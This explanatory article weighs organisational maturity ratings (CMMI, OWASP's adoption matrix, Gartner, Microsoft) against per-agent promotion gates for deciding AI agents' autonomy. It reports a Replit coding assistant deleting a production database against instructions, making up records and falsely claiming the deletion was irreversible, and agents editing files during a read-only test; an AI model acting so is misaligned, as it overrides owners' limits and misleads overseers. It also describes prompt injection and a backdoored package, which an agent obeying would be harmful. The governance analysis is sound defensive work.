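# Organisational maturity levels as a gate on AI agent autonomy

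## What maturity levels and agent autonomy mean

A maturity level is a rank that assessors give an organisation for how well it defines, measures and improves its processes. The best-known scale has five levels and comes from software engineering, where assessors have used the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) and its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), to rank organisations since around 1990. In 2026 several proposals put such levels to a new use, deciding how much freedom an organisation may give its AI agents. These agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools such as code, email or databases.

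A maturity gate is a rule that allows a given scope of agent activity only in organisations at or above a set maturity level. For example, suppose a company that runs an online payment service has an agent that monitors its production systems, the live servers and databases that customers depend on, and drafts a repair when something breaks. An engineer approves each repair. After some months of good repairs, the company wants the agent to make changes at night without approval. But the governance framework the company follows reserves unsupervised changes to production for organisations at a higher maturity level, so the engineer stays on call. The agent may be excellent, but the gate depends on the company's maturity level, and the dispute over such gates is largely about whether that is the right criterion.

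Maturity frameworks for agents exist. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, included an Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model in its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the model is meant to close the gap between the agents organisations deploy and the governance those agents require.

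### From defence contracts to CMMI

The US Department of Defense buys much of its software from outside firms, and in the 1980s it had no dependable way to tell beforehand which of them could deliver. It had founded the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University to study how people develop software and spread effective practices. *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) traces that model to a federal request for a method of assessing the capability of software contractors.

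Watts Humphrey, who came to the SEI from IBM, set out the framework in reports from 1987 onwards and in a 1989 book, *Managing the Software Process*. A questionnaire also came out in 1987, but the SEI meant it as an orientation tool for assessors and did not recommend using it alone to estimate maturity. After four years of experience with the framework and questionnaire, the SEI and its affiliates wrote the full model, CMM, and published version 1.0 in 1991 and version 1.1 in 1993.

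The model rests on the claim that the way an organisation works affects the quality of its software. In *From Anarchy to Optimizing* (1993), an article for working programmers in the magazine Software Development, Steve McConnell writes that the skill of one or two programmers largely determines the quality of the program on a small project, while on larger projects the process in which they work also has a strong effect. If he is right, a buyer can look at how a supplier works and learn something about software that nobody has written yet.

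Similar models for systems engineering, software acquisition, workforce management and product development soon followed CMM. An organisation that used several of them paid for separate training and appraisals for each. The Pentagon's acquisition office and a trade body, the National Defense Industrial Association, therefore sponsored merging the models, and companies and government agencies lent staff to work on this with the Software Engineering Institute. The resulting model, CMMI, was replacing the older ones by late 2002.

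The CMMI Institute now runs the model. Its *Acknowledgements* describe it as a subsidiary of ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology. The current release is version 4.0, the CMMI Artificial Intelligence Maturity (AIM) Model, and the institute aligned its *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026) with this release in July 2026. CMMI sorts its practices into 31 practice areas, such as planning or configuration management (keeping track of versions and changes). ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model* reports AI-related additions in all 31 areas and in nearly half of the practices. The model now covers far more than software, with separate domains for services, suppliers, security and data, among others. It describes what an organisation should do but not how, so two companies at the same level can work quite differently.

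### The five levels

The level descriptions in the table follow CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance*. The example practices are simplified from ISACA's *CMMI Content Changes* (2023), the release notes for version 3.0.

| Level | Name in CMM | Name in CMMI | State of the organisation | Example practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Initial | Work gets done, often late and over budget | Identify, evaluate and select suppliers |
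| 2 | Repeatable | Managed | Each project plans, measures and controls its work | Check that plans are feasible, given the resources available |
| 3 | Defined | Defined | Organisation-wide standards guide every project | Keep an up-to-date library of the organisation's processes for staff to use |
| 4 | Managed | Quantitatively Managed | Data and numerical targets steer the work | Build the ability to apply statistical techniques to the work |
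| 5 | Optimizing | Optimizing | The organisation keeps improving and can respond to change | Use what the analysis of a problem's causes has taught to improve performance across the organisation |

CMM called its Level 4 "Managed", but CMMI uses that name for Level 2, so the term may refer to a different level in older studies. The CMMI Institute also lists a Level 0, "Incomplete", for organisations where work may not get finished.

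McConnell renamed the five levels anarchy, folklore, standards, measurement and optimization. A Level 2 organisation has learned to plan and to meet its estimates, but it loses that knowledge when the people who hold it leave. A Level 3 organisation has written its process down but has not yet collected data on whether it works, so staff still argue about it. Level 4 adds measurements that can settle the argument. At Level 5, the organisation changes one part of its process, measures the effect and keeps the change if the results improve. Reaching Level 3 is therefore evidence that an organisation has a standard way of working, but only weak evidence that the standard is a good one. Even Level 3 was rare at first, and the Software Development article cites an estimate that about one percent of organisations were above Level 2 in late 1991.

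### How an appraisal produces a level

An appraisal is a structured examination of documents and interviews that assessors use to assign a maturity level. In the method the SEI introduced for CMM in 1995, the assessors first set the scope, wrote a plan, trained the team and sent out questionnaires. On site they interviewed project leaders, then middle managers, then representatives of the functional areas, and after each round they consolidated what they had heard. They presented draft findings to the organisation before rating anything, and final findings afterwards.

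CMM has 18 "key process areas", each belonging to one of Levels 2 to 5, and 52 goals spread across them. Assessors judge whether the organisation achieves each goal, then use those judgements to rate each process area "Fully Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". According to Jung and Goldenson, an organisation is at level *k* if every process area up to and including level *k* is Fully Satisfied. An organisation that fails Level 2 is at Level 1. Because ratings are not averaged, strength in one area cannot make up for failure in another. Assessors also pool their judgements across several projects, so the level describes the whole unit under appraisal and may fit any single project badly.

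CMMI appraisals kept this structure. In its 2001 appraisal handbook, the Software Engineering Institute instructed assessors to verify the evidence, record whether each practice had objective evidence, document the gaps and then rate the goals. The final result was either a single maturity level or a "capability profile" with a separate rating for each process area.

Today licensed partners of ISACA lead the appraisals. The CMMI Institute offers a benchmark appraisal, which aims at high accuracy and requires a target maturity level, and a lighter evaluation appraisal, which helps an organisation see its progress. A complete rating states the level, the domain it applies to (such as software and product development) and an expiry date. ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) advises government buyers to check the expiry date.

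Most maturity models for AI agents are backed by less rigorous evidence than a benchmark appraisal. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) compared models that place companies on a scale of readiness for agents and found that their evidence came from self-assessment, surveys, interviews or simulation. A company that scores itself on a web form may therefore report the same "Level 3" as one that has been through a benchmark appraisal.

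### One missing practice, rated two ways

Appraisals use two kinds of model, staged and continuous. In a staged model, an organisation reaches a level only when every practice required at that level and below is in place. A continuous model rates each area of practice separately, giving a profile instead of a single rank. CMM was staged, while CMMI allows both kinds of rating. CMMI's continuous ratings use "capability levels" from 0 to 3 in each practice area. At level 1 the practices are incomplete, at level 2 they form a simple but complete set, and at level 3 projects also draw on the organisation's own standards.

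Suppose the payment company does everything CMMI requires up to Level 3, except that nobody checks whether plans are feasible given the people and resources available, which is the Level 2 example in the table above. Now suppose a second company has only rudimentary practices in every area.

| | Payment company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (capability level) | 1 | 1 |
| Every other practice area (capability level) | 3 | 1 |
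| Maturity level under the staged rule | 1 | 1 |

Under the staged rule, the payment company does not reach Level 2 because its planning falls short of that level. Its Level 3 practices don't count until it fixes its planning, so it has the same rank as a company that has hardly begun. The continuous profile distinguishes the two companies and shows that planning is the payment company's weak area.

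The example assumes that the practice is completely absent. CMM assessors typically had only the two ratings to choose from, but CMMI appraisals later introduced a four-point scale for how far an organisation has implemented a practice, so a partly implemented practice need not count as missing. The two kinds of model also overlap somewhat. Jung and Goldenson point out that ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for continuous ratings, ties some processes closely to particular levels.

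The choice between a staged level and a profile matters for a maturity gate. A gate set at staged Level 3 excludes the payment company because of its planning, which has little to do with whether its engineers could undo a bad change. A gate that used the profile could instead require high ratings in areas such as configuration management and incident resolution. Someone would then have to work out which practice areas matter for agents, whereas the staged model requires all of them.

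### Autonomy, capability and scope

Naik and colleagues describe an agent as a control loop around a large language model. The system plans, calls tools, reads and writes memory, acts on its surroundings and decides when to stop. When people talk about "how much" an agent may do, they mix three separate matters.

Capability is what the agent can do. Scope is the tasks, tools, data and systems that the organisation lets it take on or use. Autonomy is how far it may act without a person approving each step. The payment company's agent can write a command that deletes a database (capability). It has credentials for the servers but not for customer records (scope), and it waits for an engineer before it changes anything (autonomy).

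Scope, autonomy and capability can each change independently. The company could connect the agent to twenty more systems and still approve every action, which widens only its scope. It could let the agent restart one unimportant service without approval, which gives it a lot of autonomy within a very small scope. A better underlying model can raise capability without any change to permissions. In the opening case, the company wants to give the agent more autonomy but not more scope, since the list of systems stays the same. OWASP makes a similar distinction. According to VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, its report considers autonomy across every category of agent, because a supervised agent and a fully autonomous one can create very different risks with similar tools.

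A gate can restrict an agent's scope or autonomy, because both are permissions that an organisation grants, but it does not directly limit capability. Naik and colleagues similarly distinguish tool-use capability, which benchmarks commonly measure, from tool governance, which concerns what an agent may invoke, with what inputs and under whose approval. They find that agent benchmarks rarely separate the two, so a high score may provide little information about the controls on an agent.

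CMMI's capability terms are easy to misread here because they describe organisations and their practices, not how able an agent is. The CMMI Institute's guidance defines a capability as anything an organisation must do well to get meaningful business results, and a capability level rates a practice area.

### Grading the organisation, the agent or the task

Anyone who wants to tie an agent's autonomy to a grade has to decide what to grade, and CMMI grades the organisation. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5* that the Indian IT services company Infosys became the first to hold Level 5 on the CMMI AI model in November 2026, after an assessment that sampled more than 1,000 projects. The rating covers how Infosys governs, deploys and measures AI across a company of more than 325,000 people and does not test any particular agent.

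*AgentStripes* grades a single released version of an agent. Assessors check 40 properties, such as whether a run can continue without limit and whether actions with real-world effects wait for approval, and then assign the release one of eight levels. The result lapses with the next release. A CMMI rating, by contrast, stays valid until its expiry date, however often the company replaces its agents before then.

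Grading the task means assessing what could go wrong with a particular piece of work. Naik and colleagues list one method, AURA, that gives a risk score to an agent's action in its context. They also list a prototype from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The prototype falls between grading the agent and grading the task, because it grades an agent product separately for each task the product supports. Scales of autonomy differ from all of these because they describe how freely an agent operates, not whether it should have that freedom.

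A company's maturity grade can easily differ from its agent's, as when a disciplined company installs a badly built agent or a company where nobody reads the alerts installs a well-built one. At the payment company, the same agent might restart a crashed web server, which is easy to reverse, or alter the table that records who has paid whom, which may not be. A maturity gate depends only on the company, so it would treat both jobs alike unless its scope distinguished them. The main alternative is a promotion gate, which widens an agent's autonomy when its own record and tests meet set conditions. The company could then use those months of good repairs as evidence, though repairs to web servers may be poor evidence of how the agent would handle payment records.

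## The case for limiting agents by the organisation's maturity

The payment company can learn something about its agent from months of good repairs, but supporters of maturity gates worry more about a repair going wrong. Someone at the company then has to notice, work out which systems the agent can reach, and stop it. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security who co-led the OWASP report, presented OWASP's maturity model in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel said at the presentation that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. Their governance still suits copilots, which assist a person, while their teams already run custom agents and systems of several agents.

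The argument for a gate has four premises:

1. Agent failures often happen because an organisation has no inventory of its agents, gives them too many permissions, does not monitor them or cannot stop them.
2. These controls belong to the organisation and not to the agent.
3. The controls build on one another, so an organisation has to acquire them in order.
4. Granting wide scope before the controls exist does more harm than waiting for them.

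If all four hold, an organisation should widen what its agents may do only as its governance matures.

### Missing controls and agent failures

In 2025, the first edition of OWASP's report described threats that seemed plausible. By the 2026 edition, nearly every category of risk had real incidents, vendor advisories or catalogued vulnerabilities behind it, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

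The incident closest to the payment company's plans happened in 2025, when a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It then made up thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion couldn't be reversed. No attacker was involved, but OWASP treats the case as a failure of permissions because an attacker who hijacked the assistant could have used the same access. On this view, withholding the credentials an agent would need to delete a database is much safer than telling it not to.

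Inventories also matter when an attacker compromises software that agents rely on. In March 2026 an autonomous attack bot stole the publishing credentials for LiteLLM, a software package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, and released two versions with a backdoor. They stayed on the main public index of Python packages for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. A company that did not know which of its agents relied on LiteLLM would have struggled to tell whether the attack had reached it.

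Many companies are probably in that position. According to IBM data used by OWASP and cited by Help Net Security, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without approval. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) contrasts the 90% of organisations that claim to have visibility into their AI use with the 59% that confirm or suspect shadow AI. Cycode sells tools for finding shadow AI, but the two figures are hard to reconcile regardless of who collected them.

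This evidence shows that organisations lack controls and that some of them have had serious failures. A list of incidents has no comparison group, so it can't show how often well-governed organisations fail in the same ways.

Some failures start in the technology itself. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a calendar invitation. OWASP links this technique to six of the ten categories in its list of top risks for agents. A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved text as one stream of tokens, and nobody has a reliable way to mark some of them as commands and the rest as data. A mature organisation's agents have this weakness too. Good practice, such as keeping a list of pre-approved commands, can even backfire. A vulnerability in the coding tool Cursor let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment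 so that commands on the user's list ran malicious code without further approval.

Supporters can reply that the organisation still decides how much damage an injection can do. The researcher Simon Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, because a single injected prompt can then make an agent leak data. Meta turned this into a "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human approval may have at most two of the three. The payment company's agent reads error logs, which may contain text that a stranger typed into a payment form. It stays within the rule as long as it has no access to customer records or other private data.

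This reply defends the first premise well against the objection that the fault lies in the model. But anyone can check whether an agent follows the Rule of Two by looking at its configuration, without rating the company.

### Who owns the controls

VPNCentral lists what OWASP wants an organisation to define for its agents: who approves, monitors and retires each one, which identity it uses to access systems, which tools it may use, whether it needs approval before acting, and how staff can stop it in an emergency. Testing the agent would reveal little about most of these. For example, an agent may perform very well but have no owner because the engineer who set it up has left.

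Some controls also serve every agent, such as the inventory, the logging system and the incident response team. In the European Union, for example, financial firms have four hours to notify regulators of a major IT incident. If the payment company operates there, meeting that deadline depends largely on whether its staff are watching for incidents and know whom to call.

Agents also change quickly. OWASP surveyed 53 open-source agent projects and found that seven released updates at least daily, with one averaging a release every eight hours. Assessors could hardly finish examining one version before the next arrived. Even without a new release, an agent accumulates context, loads tools and may modify its own configuration, so OWASP concludes that "pre-deployment certification loses value the moment an agent begins". The quotation appears in *Securing AI Agents Means Following Behavior, Not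 Boundaries*, by Geordie, a security vendor that took part in the report's technical review. A monitoring team, however, can keep working from one release to the next.

The same reasoning weakens organisational ratings, because a company may hire, reorganise and connect new agents before its rating expires. Supporters would have to argue that organisations change more slowly than software, which is plausible, although a company can lose its monitoring team within a day.

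Ownership is least clear when the agent comes from a vendor. OWASP describes the simplest kind of approved assistant as fully under the vendor's control, and the organisation controls identity, tools and boundaries only when it builds the agent in-house. Between these cases, the vendor and the organisation share responsibility awkwardly. Geordie gives the example of an AI vendor with broad delegated access to its customers' systems. If attackers break into the vendor, they can use permissions that the customer legitimately granted, without triggering safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. The customer chose how much access to grant but has no influence over how well the vendor protects it. The second premise is therefore strongest for custom agents, which also tend to be the ones whose scope is disputed.

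### Whether controls come in order

It is sensible to introduce controls on agents in sequence, because some depend on others. A company cannot set permissions for an agent it does not know about. It cannot tell whether an agent is misbehaving unless it has recorded what the agent is supposed to do, since, as Geordie points out, the same action may be routine for one agent and a breach for another. A kill switch is of little use unless someone notices when an agent needs to be stopped.

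Gartner, a research and advisory firm, has a similar sequence. IT-Online (2026) reports that it sorts agents into four levels of autonomy and asks for more controls at each:

- **Observe.** The agent only reads defined data and shows its output to the person who asked. Gartner recommends limits on data access, user authentication, usage logs and basic testing.
- **Advise.** The agent drafts or recommends, and people carry out the actions. The organisation should also test accuracy and teach users how far to rely on the output.
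- **Act with approval.** The agent changes data or settings after a person approves each action. This calls for strong security testing, approval records and a plan for incidents involving agents.
- **Act autonomously.** People review exceptions, logs and overall results. The organisation needs continuous monitoring, enforced limits, fast rollback, clear ownership and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the agent when it crosses a threshold.

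Gartner's account of the third level helps explain why supporters of gates want more than human approval. Shiva Varma, an analyst at the firm, warns that approvals can degrade under time pressure or fatigue and create a false sense of safety. After approving forty good repairs in a row, the payment company's engineer may not read the forty-first closely.

However, these dependencies hold between particular controls, so they don't show that whole organisations advance one level at a time. For example, the payment company could fit its first agent with a kill switch on the first day, long before it had an inventory of every AI tool it used.

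A draft maturity model on the labs site of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, makes the stronger claim that organisations really do progress through CMMI's stages. The site labels its papers as unofficial, AI-assisted research, so the claim needs support from other sources. The draft also averages its scores, which is odd if each stage depends on the one below.

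### The price of waiting

Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after incidents in production. If that is roughly right, many companies will end up restricting their agents anyway, and a maturity gate would spare them the incident. However, this is a forecast from a firm that sells advice on the subject.

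Gartner also says that heavy controls on simple agents slow an organisation's work and drive employees to build things in secret. Nobody owns or monitors an unapproved agent, so a gate that is too strict can lead to the unsupervised agents it was meant to prevent. John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of the OWASP project, seems aware of this risk. "I think people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability," he said at the launch, arguing that prudent governance should make adoption safe and not simply block it.

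Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025) reports that organisations with formal governance are twice as likely to adopt agentic AI as those without, and three times as likely to train staff on AI security tools. Google Cloud calls this "The Maturity Multiplier", which suggests that governance causes adoption, but large companies with big security budgets may be more likely to have both formal governance and agents. The finding also concerns how many organisations adopt agents, and provides little evidence of how safely they run them.

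The fourth premise is much easier to defend if the gate requires little governance for a simple assistant and a lot for a powerful agent. OWASP built its model this way.

### The OWASP matrix

OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model crosses the kind of AI that an organisation uses with the maturity of its governance. The first axis consists of deployment tiers. Infosecurity Magazine gives these:

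| Tier | Kind of AI | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI | Staff use tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | Vendor-embedded assistant | The vendor has full control |
| AT2 | Platform-integrated | It works with the organisation's data but cannot execute arbitrary code |
| AT3 | Citizen-developer agent | Staff configure it with little or no programming, and it acts on real data |
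| AT4 | Code-executing agent | It writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges |
| AT5 | Custom in-house agent | The organisation built it and controls its identity, tools and boundaries |

The second axis is the organisation's governance level. The descriptions below are based on Infosecurity Magazine for Levels 0 to 3 and on VPNCentral for Level 4.

| Level | Name | State of governance |
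|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware and ad hoc | No policies for agents, minimal logging, generic handling of incidents |
| 1 | Experimentation without guardrails | Pilot projects with no defined limits on autonomy and no clear accountability |
| 2 | Policy-defined, human-in-the-loop | Formal policies, a named owner and logs; people must take part in high-impact decisions; monitoring is periodic |
| 3 | Integrated, continuous oversight | Real-time dashboards, kill switches, workflows sorted by risk, and policies that software can enforce |
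| 4 | Adaptive governance | Controls keep changing along with agents, threats and regulations |

Accounts of the model disagree about its size. Infosecurity Magazine lists six tiers and four levels, whereas Cycode lists nine tiers and five levels, or 45 cells. The larger count is more likely to be complete, because Infosecurity Magazine describes axes that extend to multi-agent systems, federated systems and adaptive automated enforcement but includes none of these in its lists. VPNCentral also has a fifth level, though it uses different names for some of the others.

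To use the matrix, an organisation first has to find its agents. According to Cycode, OWASP expects this to take several quarters because most organisations lack the tools for it. The organisation then assigns each agent a tier, assesses its governance level and looks up the cell where the two meet. Green means that governance matches the deployment, yellow means that the security and governance teams may not have full oversight, and red means that the deployment is ahead of its governance. Fogel's advice was "Don't operate in the red cells." Cycode reports that OWASP marks a few combinations as "do not deploy" at any governance level below 3. OWASP treats shadow AI separately because it holds that an organisation can only eliminate shadow AI, not govern it in place.

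An organisation that finds an agent in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. For organisations that invest in new controls, OWASP recommends live baselines of normal behaviour, real-time containment, joint incident response by safety and security teams, and short-lived credentials that let staff trace and limit each action. It does not think stricter versions of ordinary security measures will do, because agents work at a speed and scale that people cannot follow.

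### Placing one agent in the matrix

Suppose the payment company bought its repair agent from a vendor. The agent writes commands and runs them on the company's cloud servers after an engineer approves them, so it belongs in AT4. The company has a written policy for agents, a named owner, and logs that someone reviews every month, so its governance is at Level 2.

Now the company wants to drop the approvals at night. This fits Level 2 badly, because at that level people are supposed to take part in high-impact decisions, and a monthly review might find a bad change three weeks after the agent made it. In this example, the company therefore treats the combination as red.

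The organisation could raise its governance to Level 3 by adding live monitoring, a kill switch and rules that software enforces. That would take time and money, but the new controls could serve its other agents as well. Or it could restrict the agent, either by keeping the approvals or by letting the agent do nothing at night except restart one unimportant service. If the agent could only draft repairs and not run code, it would look more like AT2, which Level 2 governance could plausibly handle.

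The example also shows a gap in the matrix. The payment company's question is about autonomy, but the tiers mostly depend on who built and controls the agent and whether it can execute code. This agent is in AT4 with or without an engineer's approval, so the company could switch it from supervised to unsupervised work without moving to another cell. OWASP does deal with autonomy elsewhere, in the descriptions of the governance levels, in the second remedy and in a separate classification of agents.

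The matrix is still a better gate than a single threshold for all agents. A company at Level 1 may use a vendor's assistant while it works on its governance, and only its riskier agents have to wait. This largely answers the complaint about over-restriction. It also makes the matrix partly a way of grading agents, since the company can't use its governance level to determine what an agent may do until someone has put that agent in a tier.

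### Microsoft's profile and other advisory models

Microsoft's maturity model for agents rates each of five "pillars" of capability from Level 100 to Level 500. *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* tells users not to combine the ratings into a single overall score, because that could hide critical gaps. Microsoft expects uneven results, such as an organisation that is strong in security and governance but has barely started to redesign its processes.

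Users rate each pillar on what is consistently true of the organisation, ignoring plans and isolated successes. They then plot the ratings on a radar chart. A dent in the chart shows which weakness is likely to cause trouble as the organisation uses more agents. Microsoft suggests choosing one or two pillars and raising each by one level. For instance, a company might set up consistent metrics and dashboards to move its rating for measuring the value of AI from Level 200 to Level 300. Organisations should repeat the assessment periodically and take incidents into account.

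In CMMI's terms this is a continuous model. Microsoft accepts part of the third premise, warning that some pillars depend on others and that a company may scale up its technology without the operations or governance to match. But it tells organisations not to try to advance every pillar at once, whereas a staged gate requires every required area to reach the set level.

In Microsoft's model, a low rating comes with suggestions. At Level 100 of *Pillar 5*, which covers organisation and culture, agents have no clear owner for their value or risk. The "opportunity to progress" listed beside this description includes finding an executive sponsor and encouraging early exploration with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has an obvious interest in recommending it. Still, the advice is closer to OWASP's than it looks, because an assistant embedded in a vendor's product is near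 the bottom of OWASP's tiers.

Several other models of 2026 also advise without setting a gate:

- Cochran (2026), in *AI Security Maturity Model*, written for the security training organisation SANS Institute, states that the right level "is not universal" and depends on how an organisation uses AI, its industry, its regulations and its tolerance for risk. The model has five stages, from "Unaware" to "Optimizing". Cycode adds that SANS would rather see a thirty-person company with a documented Stage 2 than a large enterprise that claims Stage 3 with nothing behind it.
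- The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Security Maturity Model rates twelve categories on five levels. Cycode reports that the alliance warns against aiming for Level 5 in most of them.
- The Software Engineering Institute, where CMM began, released an AI Adoption Maturity Model with the consulting firm Accenture. Its main purpose is to help companies get value from AI. Carnegie Mellon University introduced it with the figures that 95% of companies report little or no return from their AI efforts and only 8% have scaled AI across the enterprise.

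CMMI's own AI model rates organisations, but a rating would give an agent permissions only if a customer or regulator wrote a rule that used it. The pilot organisations have described the model mainly as a guide and a credential. In ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026*, Raymond Roberts, chief executive of the pilot organisation GTSC, values it for providing an "honest baseline". Infosys, another pilot organisation, contributed to the model's content and assessment method and now holds Level 5.

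Of these models, only OWASP's limits the kinds of agent an organisation may deploy according to the organisation's governance level. Gartner's is similar, but it ties an agent's autonomy to a set of controls and does not rank the organisation. OWASP's rule is voluntary, so a company that ignores a red cell will face no penalty unless a customer, insurer or regulator adopts the matrix.

### What evidence has to decide

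The first two premises support a fairly modest rule that an agent should not get wide scope until certain controls are in place. A company could meet this rule with a checklist. For the repair agent, the list would include an owner, narrow permissions, a log that someone watches and a kill switch that staff have tested. A maturity gate requires more, because the organisation's maturity rank also covers many other practices.

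Supporters can give a reason for wanting the rank. A customer or regulator cannot inspect every control at every company and needs something short to go on, as the Pentagon did with its software contractors. A company can also put together a good checklist for one agent and neglect the next, whereas a high level is supposed to show that it works carefully as a matter of habit. Whether this is a good enough reason depends on several claims that argument alone can't settle:

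- **Higher levels go with fewer failures.** The comparison has to allow for company size and budget, since rich companies may buy both better ratings and better engineers. It also has to count defects or incidents, not how many companies adopt agents.
- **Assessors agree.** If two competent teams could examine the payment company and put it at different levels, its agent's scope would depend partly on which team it hired.
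- **The rated practices are the ones that matter for agents.** A practice that helps people deliver software on time may do nothing to stop an agent that deletes a database in seconds.
- **Organisations acquire the practices in roughly the order of the levels.** If many have reliable kill switches and rollback before they have good planning, a staged gate will hold back agents that they could run safely.
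- **The gate reduces harm overall.** Any fair count has to include the agents that employees run in secret because the gate kept the approved ones out of reach.

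## The case for judging each agent and task instead

A company has one maturity level but may run dozens of agents. Besides its repair agent, the payment company might have an assistant that drafts replies to customers and an experimental bot that an engineer built over a weekend. A gate with a single threshold either admits or blocks all three. OWASP's matrix avoids this by sorting agents into tiers, but two agents in the same tier can still differ greatly in quality. Critics of maturity gates therefore want to base an agent's autonomy on evidence of how it performs a particular task.

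AI agents given the same task in the same organisation can behave differently. RuleMesh's *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026) describes a test that the company, which sells compliance software, ran in March 2026. It asked three AI coding agents to check a web application against 118 requirements drawn from the EU's data protection law. All three found the same critical gaps, such as the lack of any way for users to export their data. But two of them also edited the application's source files, although RuleMesh had intended a read-only evaluation. Because the same organisation ran all three, its maturity level could not have predicted which agents would edit the files. This was one test on one application, and it also partly supports gating autonomy by organisational maturity, because read-only file permissions would have stopped both agents and setting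 permissions is the organisation's job.

More generally, an organisation's rating is at best indirect evidence of how its agents will behave, while the agents produce direct evidence every day. The blogger shyanming, in *Earned, Not Configured*, points out that companies widen a new employee's responsibilities as the employee's record grows. With agents, someone guesses at suitable permissions on the day of deployment and writes them into a configuration file. The agent then runs for months, and nobody uses its record to revise the guess.

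The task matters as well as the agent. shyanming sorts actions by how hard they are to undo:

- Read-only actions run freely.
- Reversible actions run with logging.
- Actions that are costly to undo need a person watching.
- Irreversible actions need a person's approval.

An action does not count as reversible "if the undo is an apology". Circumstances can also move an action up this list. For example, clearing a cache is harmless at a quiet time but can make an outage worse.

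### The Agentic Trust Framework

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a maturity model for organisations, but it has also published a system of promotion gates for agents. Josh Woodruff, who runs the advisory company MassiveScale.AI, set it out in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026). The framework applies "zero trust", a security principle under which no user or system gets access by default, to agents. Every agent starts with little autonomy and has to earn more. The ranks have job titles:

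| Rank | What the agent may do | Minimum time at the rank below | Accuracy | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | None | None set | None set |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out only after approval | 2 weeks | None set | Above 99% |
| Senior | Carry out permitted kinds of action, then notify people | 4 weeks | Above 95% | Above 99.5% |
| Principal | Act independently within a domain and pass unusual cases to people | 8 weeks | Above 99% | Above 99.9% |

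An agent must pass five gates for every promotion. The first is performance, which covers the time, accuracy and availability figures. The second is security validation, which starts with a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit. Candidates for Senior also undergo penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and candidates for Principal undergo adversarial testing as well. The third gate is business value, and the fourth is a record free of critical incidents at the current rank. The fifth is sign-off by the technical and business owners. The security team must also approve promotions to Senior and above, and a risk committee must approve promotions to Principal. Rising from Intern to Principal takes at least 14 weeks.

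The payment company's repair agent already works like a Junior, since an engineer approves each repair. If it made changes unsupervised at night, it would be a Senior. To allow that, the company would need at least four weeks of records with more than 95% of the agent's recommendations accepted, a penetration test, no critical incidents and the three sign-offs. It would also have to calculate its return on investment, which helps it decide whether the agent is worth having but isn't evidence that the agent is safe.

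The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on how often people accept the agent's recommendations. The Cloud Security Alliance itself lists approval fatigue among the main risks at the Junior rank. An engineer who has stopped reading the proposals will accept nearly all of them, and the agent will qualify for promotion to a rank where nobody approves its actions beforehand. The thresholds also set a number of weeks but no minimum number of cases, so an agent that made five recommendations in a month and had all five accepted would meet the accuracy requirement.

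The Alliance gives one example, a healthcare IT team that adopted the framework after a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many privileges. Its agent spent two weeks as an Intern and then four as a Junior, and the team came to approve more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The account ends before the agent does anything without approval, so it provides no evidence about the riskier, higher ranks.

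An agent can also lose rank. The Alliance's article says that any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal, and *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (Woodruff, 2026) extends the rule to agents in general. RuleMesh gives more detailed rules that appear in neither article. It says that a critical incident returns an agent of any rank to Intern, and that three minor incidents within an evaluation period lower its rank by one.

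Woodruff also reports that two organisations built software to the specification within 30 days of publication. A team at Microsoft built one version, ran 11 agents for 11 days and logged over 7,000 governance decisions. This is good evidence that engineers can build such a system, but not evidence about whether agents that earn promotion cause fewer incidents than agents given permissions some other way.

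### Automatic promotion and demotion

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a scheme in which software does most of the work of assessing agents. It has four tiers, from "Probation" to "Autonomous". The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, weighting accuracy at 25%, efficiency at 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance at 20% each. An agent moves up if its score stays above the promotion threshold for the whole window. It moves down as soon as its safety score drops below a set floor or the system detects an injected instruction.

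The main weakness of a weighted average is that speed and accuracy can make up for unsafe behaviour, and the safety floor prevents this. Without the floor, an agent that scores 60 for safety and 100 for everything else would fall in the "Autonomous" range of 91 to 100, because its weighted score is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92. CMM's staged rule similarly prevents organisations from offsetting failure in one area with strength in another.

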